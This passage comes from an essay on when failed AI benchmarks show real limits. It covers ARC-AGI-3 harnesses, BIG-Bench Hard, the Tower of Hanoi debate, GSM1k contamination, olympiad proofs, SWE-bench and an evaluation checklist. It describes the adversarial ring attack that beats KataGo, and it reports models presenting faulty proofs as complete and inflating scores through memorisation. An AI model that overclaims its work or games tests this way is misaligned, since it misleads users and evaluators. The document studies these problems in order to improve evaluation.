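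Constantin also objects to the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it changes both the model and the harness. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the standard harness, and changing the harness added the other 37 points of the 92-point gap. The split is different if the adapter would have added 25 points to Sol's score on the semi-private games, as OpenAI's settings did on the public ones. In that case, the harness accounts for 25 points and the better model for 67.

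Constantin's title overstates the case on either division. Sol had similar settings in July and still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Astra's near-perfect score needed both a better model and a harness that retained what the model had worked out.

### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize had anticipated the argument about harnesses. It wrote in its March paper that it aims to measure a model's general intelligence, not "the amount of human intelligence" that went into a system built for the test. People at the testing centre get no briefing on strategy, so a model shouldn't get one either.

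The ARC Prize Foundation also had evidence from hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games and testing the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness that helps on some games but not on others may contain its builders' understanding of those games, which is not what the foundation wants to measure.

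This is a good reason to keep special harnesses off the main leaderboard, but the same experiment undermines the stronger conclusions that people drew in April. The Duke harness lets the model write short programs to search the record of its past moves. With it, a model that "scored 0.5%" could play at least one of these games about as efficiently as a person, and ARC Prize published both results in the same paper. In December, a paper using a similar approach, by Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, and several co-authors, won first place in ARC Prize's paper competition.

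The standard harness also doesn't give people and models the same test. People in the testing centre remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, while a model in the standard harness carries over only what it wrote down. To match those conditions, ARC Prize would have to wipe people's memories after every move and hand them their own notes. Some would surely do worse, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason.

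Chollet accepted part of this. In his reply to OpenAI, he still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but he said general settings are fair if any customer can use them, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize allows both harnesses under its current testing policy, where it says that they "answer different evaluation questions".

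The early scores did show that, in the spring of 2026, no leading model with a minimal interface could learn an unfamiliar game nearly as efficiently as a person. Restoring Sol's memory closed only part of the gap, and forgetting does not obviously explain why a model would mistake a new game for Breakout. The harness may also explain less of the Claude models' poor results, since The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize was using an old interface for OpenAI's models, without features that the Claude interface already had. A claim about limits that covered only those models and that set-up would have been correct, but out of date within about four months.

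### Better models, or models trained for the test?

With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. ARC Prize described that harness similarly in March and September, so a change in the software probably doesn't explain the rise. Either the models became better at learning new games, or their developers trained them for this kind of game.

ARC Prize believes that training of the second kind, deliberate or not, affected its first two tests. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the paper cites a response from Gemini 3 Deep Think to a task that stored colours as numbers. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the test nor which number stood for which colour, yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta.

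ARC-AGI-3 has no such giveaway. Its designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, and ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the games it sends them. These measures make memorising the answers unlikely, but anyone could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style.

The prize competition shows that specialised systems can score highly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open model that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and saves what it learns in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, although the games and rules differ. On ARC-AGI-2, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch,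 scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The previous year's winning entry scored 24% on the private tasks. Nobody would call so small a model generally intelligent, so a high ARC-AGI score is weaker evidence of general intelligence than people assumed when scores were low.

Results on other tasks suggest real improvement. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI chose that example itself, so GPT-6 Astra's good performance in the robot study is more neutral evidence. I suspect both causes contributed, but we can't tell from the published scores how much each did. It would help to test the March and December models in the same harness on new games from designers with no connection to ARC Prize.

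Whether a model learned through targeted training hardly matters to the claim that LLMs are by nature unable to do such things, because the model can do them either way. It matters a great deal to Chollet's claim that AI has many skills but no general intelligence. If developers have to train for each new test, he is largely right, and a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 does not refute him. ARC Prize is already working on a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, planned for early 2027.

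### Two collections of failures from 2022

Two older collections of tasks are a more direct check than ARC Prize's games on what happens to selected failures. Their builders chose tasks by checking which ones models failed, which ARC Prize did not do, and other people then tested new models or new prompts on those tasks.

BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) began with 78 tasks that had simple scoring and results from human raters. They removed the 42 on which some model had already beaten the average rater and another 13 that were extremely hard, which left 23.

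Earlier tests had asked for the answer straight away, so the researchers tried a prompt with worked examples that reasoned step by step. OpenAI's Codex rose from an average of 56.6% to 73.9%, compared with 67.7% for the average human rater, and beat the raters on 17 of the 23 tasks. Google's PaLM beat them on 10. Because the tasks had been selected for low scores, some recovery was likely through regression to the mean, but the comparison between prompts used the same model on the same questions. Much of the apparent gap between the models and the raters arose because the earlier prompts didn't let the models write out their reasoning.

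In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.1% on BIG-Bench Hard. The next year, researchers at Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, because the originals no longer distinguished between good models.

The second collection came from a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked the public for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. Larger models tended to judge by whether the person won and to ignore the odds. If such errors reliably got worse as models grew, that would seriously limit what size alone could achieve.

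In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on a range of models up to the largest PaLM, which was trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six tasks, and kept falling on four. Their explanation is that many of these tasks contain an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized ones do the misleading task, and the largest do the intended one. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved the results further. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect.

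Six of the 11 trends reversed within about a year, and four did not. Those four are evidence that a larger model doesn't fix everything. The latest models retested were from 2022 and 2023, so the results don't show whether models from 2026 still make these mistakes.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included some of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involve jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying people across a river under rules about who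 may be left with whom.

Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Many readers took these results as proof that the models only imitate reasoning.

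The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen wrote it with help from Claude and later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. It makes three objections, some better than others.

The first is that the models ran out of space. A tower of N discs needs 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. The table assumes about ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a model would get the whole list right if it made each move correctly 99.9% of the time, a figure I have invented for illustration:

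| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot list all the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 or more discs, so failures on those puzzles are not evidence about its reasoning. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs, where the list would take up a sixth of the token limit or less, so the limit does not explain why the failures began there.

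The last column suggests a more ordinary explanation for the collapse. A single wrong move ruins the answer, so a model that is equally reliable on every move will still go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as the list of moves gets longer. This is a real weakness, but a sudden fall to zero is not by itself evidence that the model stopped reasoning.

The second objection, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, is correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, and Apple's test marked the models wrong for failing to get them across. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

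Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tested both points in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because crossings that large need a bigger boat, and with four seats the player can repeat one pattern until everyone is across. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. The retest therefore undercut most of the original river result but supported much of the tower result.

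Lawsen's third objection is that models could write a short program that solves the 15-disc tower. They could, but such programs are common in introductory textbooks. Writing one shows that the model knows the method, which is a good reply to the paper's title, but Apple had not denied that models know the method. Apple found that the models could not carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves, and the program does little to rebut that finding.

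In later work, models completed much longer tasks before collapsing. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of a simple bookkeeping task in one go, about as many as a ten-disc tower needs. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the tower with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. They prompted the model for one move at a time, gave it the strategy, and had several copies vote on each move. This shows that the failure on long towers came from accumulated slips, which a tester can engineer away, but it doesn't show that the model can plan, because the harness did the planning.

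### What went wrong in these cases

Each of these tests required something besides the ability people took it to measure. ARC-AGI-3 required models to rebuild their understanding from short notes, early tests on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks required them to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and the Tower of Hanoi required hundreds of moves without an error. People then interpreted the failures as a lack of general intelligence or reasoning.

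Evidence that should have made people hesitate was often published with the failure. The paper that launched ARC-AGI-3 included the Duke harness, and the paper that introduced BIG-Bench Hard included the better prompt. In both cases, it would have been enough to ask whether the same model did better when it could keep a record of its work, without waiting for a stronger one.

These cases don't show how often claims about limits turn out to be wrong. I chose them because they are well known, and most are well known because the failure turned into a success, so a limit claim from 2022 that is still true would be missing here. The closest thing to a proper count is the six reversals out of 11 on the Inverse Scaling tasks, but those tasks came from a contest for odd failures, and the count depends mostly on one family of models. To measure the error rate, someone would have to list the limit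 claims made in a given year, before looking at what became of them, and then retest them all.

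## When has a single failed benchmark been right?

Sometimes a single failed test correctly reveals a flaw that many passed tests miss. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a neural network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. Rulers appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions, and the network had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Thousands more photographs from the same source would have confirmed its high score, but a few dozen with the rulers cropped out could have exposed the problem.

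### Why one failure might outweigh many passes

Fodor makes the same argument about language models. His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained BERT on logic puzzles generated by a program. BERT was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the same program, but its accuracy fell sharply on puzzles from a slightly different program, and on the harder ones it was close to guessing. People could not have told the two sets apart. The researchers also identified the statistical patterns in the first set that BERT had been using instead of logic.

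In this case one failure does outweigh thousands of passes. All the passes came from one program and allowed the same shortcut, so together they gave little more evidence than a single pass. Fodor compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes the scores worse at predicting anything else. Mitchell says that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments for this kind of problem, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods.

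The argument is weaker when it is applied to later models. BERT dates from 2018, but in February 2025 Fodor expected the new reasoning models to have the same defect, because he saw no mechanism that would make them learn the structure of a problem. He asked for independent tests on novel problems before anyone concluded otherwise.

Those tests now exist for mathematics. The six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were published after the tested models' training data ended. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 produced complete proofs of all six in two harnesses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that adds new questions every month based on recent research papers. Models score about the same on questions from before and after their release, which is hard to explain if they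 are mostly remembering answers. A model could still be using some more abstract shortcut, but the shortcut would have to produce full proofs of unseen problems.

So passed tests can mislead, but a critic has to show that these particular ones did. Four cases come close to showing it.

### GSM1k: new questions for an old test

By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test that GSM-Symbolic later altered. Its questions had been public since 2021, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore paid people to write a new version, GSM1k, without help from a language model.

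The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, matched the estimated number of steps per question, then discarded questions until the sizes of the answers matched too. Of 2,108 draft questions, 1,205 remained. GSM-Symbolic did not match answer sizes, and larger numbers probably caused some of the score drops it reported.

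They then used human volunteers to check that the new questions matched the old ones. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.1 old questions and 4.4 new ones. Others saw four old questions beside one new one and picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Two models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but they could solve so few questions that this is weak evidence.

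These are some of the results for 63 models. The last column comes from a second prompt with different worked examples:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) | Change, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
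| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Several families of small models, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new questions at almost every size, while the strongest models showed no clear drop. But the small models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new questions.

The evidence for individual models is weaker than it looks in the table. With two-sided tests and a Holm correction for all 63 models, three drops are significant with the first prompt and two with the second. Only Math-Shepherd dropped significantly with both. The choice of prompt could also matter far more than the choice of questions. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. Its score on the new questions was 3 points higher than on GSM8K with the first prompt and 6 points lower with the second.

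Memorisation probably explains part of the gap. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a great deal, even though it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on solutions that resembled GSM8K's. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap could also come from a difference in difficulty that nobody thought to match.

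GSM1k supports only the weakest kind of limit claim, that certain models in a certain set-up were several points worse at school mathematics than their scores implied. That claim was never true of the best models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard used the same questions but had people read the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% on it, and Scale AI retired the test in January 2025. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2%, about 13 points more than it had with automatic grading. Much of that difference arose because the automatic grader had rejected answers in the wrong format.

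The warning about memorisation has held up longer for small open models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four of them for signs of memorising GSM8K. All four scored far above an older model used as a control, with the highest at 78.1% against 1.3%. Slightly rewording the questions removed these signs completely.

### The 2025 olympiad: right answers, poor proofs

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that this lets a model get full marks for faulty reasoning. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether models that did well on final answers could also write proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). They used problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best school students, and began within hours of their release,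 so no model then available could have trained on them.

Each model attempted the six problems four times. The four graders had been on national olympiad teams or in the final rounds of selection for them, and two of them marked every solution. The maximum was 42 points:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
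| Seven others, including o1-pro and Claude 3.7 | 0.9 to 2.0 |

Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models was perfect. The models skipped essential steps as "trivial", or generalized from a pattern in small numbers without proof. They also almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not solved one. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a model for its final answer. One model, QwQ, correctly found that the answer to Problem 5 was all even numbers, but gave its final answer as 2, apparently because it had learned to always end with a single number in a box.

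The graders' marks were sound, but some of the shortfall came from difficulty. The USAMO is harder than the contests on which models had been scoring well, so the comparison changed two things at once. The human standard is also lower than "none exceeding a score of 30%" might suggest. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that the median score among 340 competitors at the 2026 contest was 6 points. If the 2025 problems were about as hard, the four best models scored higher than a typical contestant, who had already qualified through earlier rounds.

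The paper concluded that LLMs were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". Four months later, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. But by May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO. The paper's conclusion was right about the best models of early 2025, but it stopped being true of the latest models somewhere between four months and about a year later.

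Two smaller findings from the study lasted longer. One was that models present invalid arguments as proofs. MathArena tests this by asking models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. When the test began in March 2026, models regularly produced "proofs" of these statements. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra produced none in 168 attempts on the August questions. It identified the statement as false in 77 attempts and reported in the other 91 that it could not prove it. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that none of the best open models beat the score a model would get by always declining to give a proof.

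The other was that models are poor judges of proofs. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini regrade the solutions, and it gave its own work 19.5 points, while human graders had given it 0.9. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a much better system that still had a little of the same weakness. At the 2026 IMO, two model-based graders accepted its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. The 2025 observations about how the models failed turned out to be a better guide to the next year than the low scores, which got most of the attention.

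### Go: beating a program that beats everyone

Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2017. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the second program.

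An early version of the attack, in 2022, tricked KataGo into passing before its territory was secure under the rules the researchers used for scoring. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality, and they were partly right. The later attack could not be dismissed that way. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all of it.

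Nobody predicted this weakness. The researchers found it by searching through an enormous number of games for a way to win, and failures found that way are usually weak evidence. This one is stronger evidence because the attack kept working in fresh games, so it was not just one lucky win. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, also learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time to look ahead made the attack less reliable but did not stop it, and the same idea worked against other top programs.

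The claim being tested also determines what a search for failures can prove. KataGo's thousands of wins are good evidence that it plays better than people on average, but poor evidence that it has no disastrous weakness, because ordinary opponents never look for one. A claim that a program is reliable against every opponent covers all possible games, so one repeatable losing strategy refutes it, however long that strategy took to find. The same strategy would be no evidence that KataGo "cannot play Go".

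Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They tested three defences, and trained a new attacker against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences often stopped the attacks they were built for, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. This suggests that the best Go programs of the time had this blind spot even after serious attempts to remove it, which is a stronger claim than either mathematics test supports. The weakness lasted at least two years while KataGo kept improving. These results don't rule out a Go program without the weakness, because all three defences still relied on learning from self-play.

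### SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor

The last case is the weakest of the four. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and by early 2026 the best models could fix about 80% of them. In February, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score. Its auditors had found flaws in more than half of the problems they checked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* also reports that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory.

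Memorised fixes inflate a model's score, while flawed problems lower it. The auditors identified about 82 flawed problems among the 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of those would score 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have solved at least about 50 of the flawed problems. Perhaps many of them could be solved with a lucky or well-informed guess, or perhaps the model already knew some of the fixes.

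SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder to memorise than SWE-bench Verified, partly because it uses private commercial code. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23%, while similar models scored more than 70% on Verified. Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, so the two scores don't show how much of the drop was due to memorisation. A version with private code and tasks matched to Verified's in length and difficulty would have tested this more directly, as GSM1k did for school mathematics by using new problems of similar difficulty.

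Scores on Pro then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Anthropic reported 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both developers used their own set-ups, so better elicitation may explain part of the rise. The 23% score correctly showed that a high score on Verified did not mean a model could handle most software work, but within months it no longer described the best models.

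*Why machines will still not rule the world* presents the gap as a sign that models cannot cope with novel situations. Its main thesis, that no machine can ever match general human intelligence, rests on a mathematical argument about complex systems and must be judged on that argument. The gap shrank too quickly to support the thesis.

### What separates these from the misleading cases?

The table compares the four cases with three of the misleading ones. "Set-ups" means different prompts or harnesses, and the last column shows whether the best models still failed a year or so later.

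| Case | Cause named beforehand | Matched test | Several models | Several set-ups | Fair human comparison | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | Yes | Yes | Weaker ones | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2025 olympiad | Yes | No | Yes | Untested | Roughly | No |
| Go | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
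| BIG-Bench Hard | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tower of Hanoi | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

These are only seven famous cases, and some of the entries are debatable, so the patterns are weak statistical evidence. Still, two features that sound convincing do little to separate the groups.

Repetition across models does little to show that a failure reflects a real limit. Nearly every case has it, including the misleading ones, because models from different companies share training methods and often take a test in the same harness. Even repetition across both models and harnesses can mislead. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, models below the frontier failed to solve Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO in all 18 of their runs, across two harnesses, although Claude Fable 5 solved it in both. A tester who had only those 18 runs would have been wrong to conclude that no current model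 could solve the problem.

Predicting the cause of a failure doesn't separate the benchmarks that were right from those that were wrong either. François Chollet had argued for years that LLMs were bad at unfamiliar problems, and ARC-AGI-3 seemed to confirm this, but the harness caused much of the failure. Although a prediction protects against choosing the explanation after seeing the result, it doesn't rule out another cause of the same low score. Nobody had predicted the weakness that the Go attack exposed, yet that finding was the most durable.

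A matched test can rule out other causes of a failure, and it can also show that a model has no problem. Because GSM1k kept the difficulty nearly constant, it could show that Yi-6B-Chat had a problem and that GPT-4o did not. No score on SWE-bench Pro alone could have shown this. The matching also has to cover the right thing. Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi keeps the rules the same, but it makes the answer longer as well as the puzzle larger, and the models' errors accumulated as the answers got longer.

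Varying the set-up seems to matter more than testing more models. The Go weakness persisted despite more search, new training and a new type of network. The failures on BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI-3 shrank once testers let the same models write out or keep their reasoning. GSM1k is in between, because its general pattern held with both prompts but many of the individual drops did not.

The human comparison is most useful when people face the same obstacle. In Go, amateurs could see the trap that KataGo missed, so difficulty alone did not explain the failure. On GSM1k, people found the new questions no harder than the old ones, so a model's drop in score was unlikely to come from harder questions. The 2025 olympiad lacked such a clear comparison, and a reader who did not know how low contestants' scores are could easily have taken 30% for a hopeless result.

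Comparing weaker and stronger models at the time of a test gives an early indication of whether a failure will persist. The drop on GSM1k was already absent in the strongest models of 2024. At the olympiad, the four best models scored at least four times as many points as any of the others, which should have made people doubt that the failure would last. KataGo's weakness showed no such trend. The comparison can mislead, however. On the Inverse Scaling tasks, larger models did worse up to a certain size, but the largest then recovered on more than half of the tasks.

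## How should evaluators combine results before claiming that a model lacks a capacity?

The weakness in KataGo was convincing because it persisted despite repeated attempts to remove it. Evaluators can test their own claims in a similar way before publishing them. The procedure below has eight steps, most of which take much less work than building a new benchmark.

### Eight steps

1. Name the capacity, the strength of the claim and the pass mark before seeing any scores. A claim about every current model at its best needs far more evidence than one about a single model in one set-up.

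2. List every benchmark that could fairly count as a test of the capacity, including those that models have solved. Otherwise readers can't tell two failures out of two from two out of twenty. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the scores draws up the list.

3. Write down the rule for choosing which of these benchmarks to run, so that readers can allow for the selection. Running all of them is best, and a random draw is next best.

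4. Test current models with good elicitation, in at least two harnesses. Small handicaps add up. If each of nine settings costs a model a tenth of its performance, it keeps only 39%, as Gringras and Salahshoor calculate. They note that this treats the losses as independent, whereas in practice one good setting can partly make up for a bad one.

5. Predict the model's score on each benchmark from its general ability, and report the residual. This helps to separate a weakness from a hard test, provided the score and the prediction come from comparable set-ups. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings. A model tested with a bare prompt may therefore fall short of a prediction based on the index even if it has no particular weakness.

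6. Where the shortfall is large, add a matched test that removes the suspected cause. It also helps to add that feature to a benchmark the model passes. If the score then drops, a fault in the original benchmark can't be the whole explanation.

7. Repeat the analysis with each benchmark left out in turn. A conclusion that disappears when one benchmark goes is a conclusion about that benchmark. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, the company does something similar with its own version of the Epoch index, recalculating it 100 times on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a range from 158 to 169. That range also covers the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so the order of the three could depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

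8. Date the claim and say what result would end it. Without a date, readers will go on applying it to later models. Without a stated end, its defenders can respond to every success by asking for a harder test.

### The procedure on an invented model

Suppose that in December 2026, testers want to check the claim that Model M cannot plan. They define planning as finding a series of actions that reaches a goal under given rules. They set the pass mark at 70% of tasks and limit the claim to M at its best. Their list has eight benchmarks of 100 tasks each, and they run them all. The last column is the better of M's two scores minus the prediction:

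| Benchmark | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 96% | 95% | 94% | +2 |
| Block stacking | 93% | 94% | 95% | −1 |
| Warehouse routes | 91% | 90% | 88% | +3 |
| Meeting schedules | 88% | 92% | 91% | +1 |
| Building timetables | 84% | 83% | 80% | +4 |
| Kitchen orders | 71% | 74% | 76% | −2 |
| Deliveries with changing orders | 41% | 44% | 75% | −31 |
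| Long sliding puzzles | 9% | 38% | 35% | +3 |

M reaches the pass mark on six of the eight benchmarks, so the claim that it can't plan is already in trouble.

On the sliding puzzles, the first harness deleted M's notes after every move. The second kept them, and M's score rose from 9% to 38%. That is still low, but it is about what models of M's ability usually score, so M has no particular weakness there. All current models may have trouble with very long plans, or the puzzles may just be hard. The testers would need scores from people to find out.

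In the delivery test, by contrast, M scores 31 points below prediction when customers change their orders while the driver is on the road, though similar models mostly pass. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst of eight results should be about 14 points below prediction on average. A shortfall of 31 points or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of such sets.

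For a matched test, the testers rerun the delivery tasks with no changes to the orders, and M's score rises from 44% to 86%. They then add changes partway through the warehouse tasks, and its score falls from 91% to 52%. Such changes lower similar models' scores by only 10 to 15 points on either set of tasks. M evidently has trouble revising a plan on both benchmarks.

Across all eight benchmarks, M falls an average of 2.6 points short of its predictions. Leaving out the deliveries turns this into a surplus of 1.4 points, while leaving out any other benchmark hardly changes it. So there is no sign of a general weakness in planning. The testers could write:

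> In December 2026, Model M solved 44% of delivery-planning tasks in which the orders changed midway, using the better of two harnesses. Based on its other results, it was expected to solve 75%. It solved 86% of the same tasks when the orders stayed the same. M plans reliably in most of the settings tested but is unreliable at revising a plan. This claim applies only to M, and it would no longer hold if M scored at least 70% on new tasks with midway order changes in any general-purpose harness.

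A critic who ran only the first harness and cited the two lowest scores could accurately write that M solved 9% of one set of planning problems and 41% of another. Most readers would conclude that M can't plan. They wouldn't know about the six passes, or that the 9% score is due in large part to the harness.

The critic would also obscure the delivery result, the only finding that somebody could use. M's defenders would point to the deleted notes, and readers who accepted that reply might dismiss the delivery result along with the puzzle results.

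### Average or minimum?

An evaluator can't tell from the average of M's better scores, 77%, that M fails more than half of the tasks with changing orders. The minimum, 38%, doesn't identify M's weakness either, because it comes from the sliding puzzles, where M does as well as expected.

How much the hidden gap matters depends on who is using the model. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models this for organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. A benchmark weights tasks in one way, and each organisation's work weights them in another. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles worst. In the simplest case, the difference in failure rates is the sum, over all the tasks, of

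(share of the organisation's work − weight in the benchmark) × failure rate

If changing deliveries made up 60% of a courier firm's planning and the other seven kinds of task shared the rest equally, M would succeed on about 59% of the firm's tasks, 18 points below its benchmark average. For a travel agency that needs only itineraries, M would succeed on 96%. Gans therefore wants providers to report results by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

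A plain average is reasonable for comparing models or following progress when nobody has a particular use in mind. But if three of the eight benchmarks were near-copies, the average would count the same skill three times. Averaging those three into a single score first avoids this.

The minimum score exaggerates gaps because it tends to reflect bad luck and hard tests, and adding a benchmark can lower it but never raise it. The minimum is the right measure when a job requires success at every step and testers have confirmed the lowest score with a second test. Even then, it can be too optimistic. If a job requires two independent steps with success rates of 96% and 44%, it will succeed only about 42% of the time.

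### The VERSIO-AI checklist

None of this works if readers can't tell what the testers ran. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that few papers describe their set-ups fully, propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four blocks. An asterisk marks the three core items:

| Block | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| A. Model | Exact version\*; provider and means of access; dates of testing |
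| B. Context | The model's tier within its family and why they chose it; the scope of the claim\*; what they compared it with |
| C. Set-up | Whether reasoning was on\*; reasoning effort; tools and retrieval; harness; prompting strategy |
| D. Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

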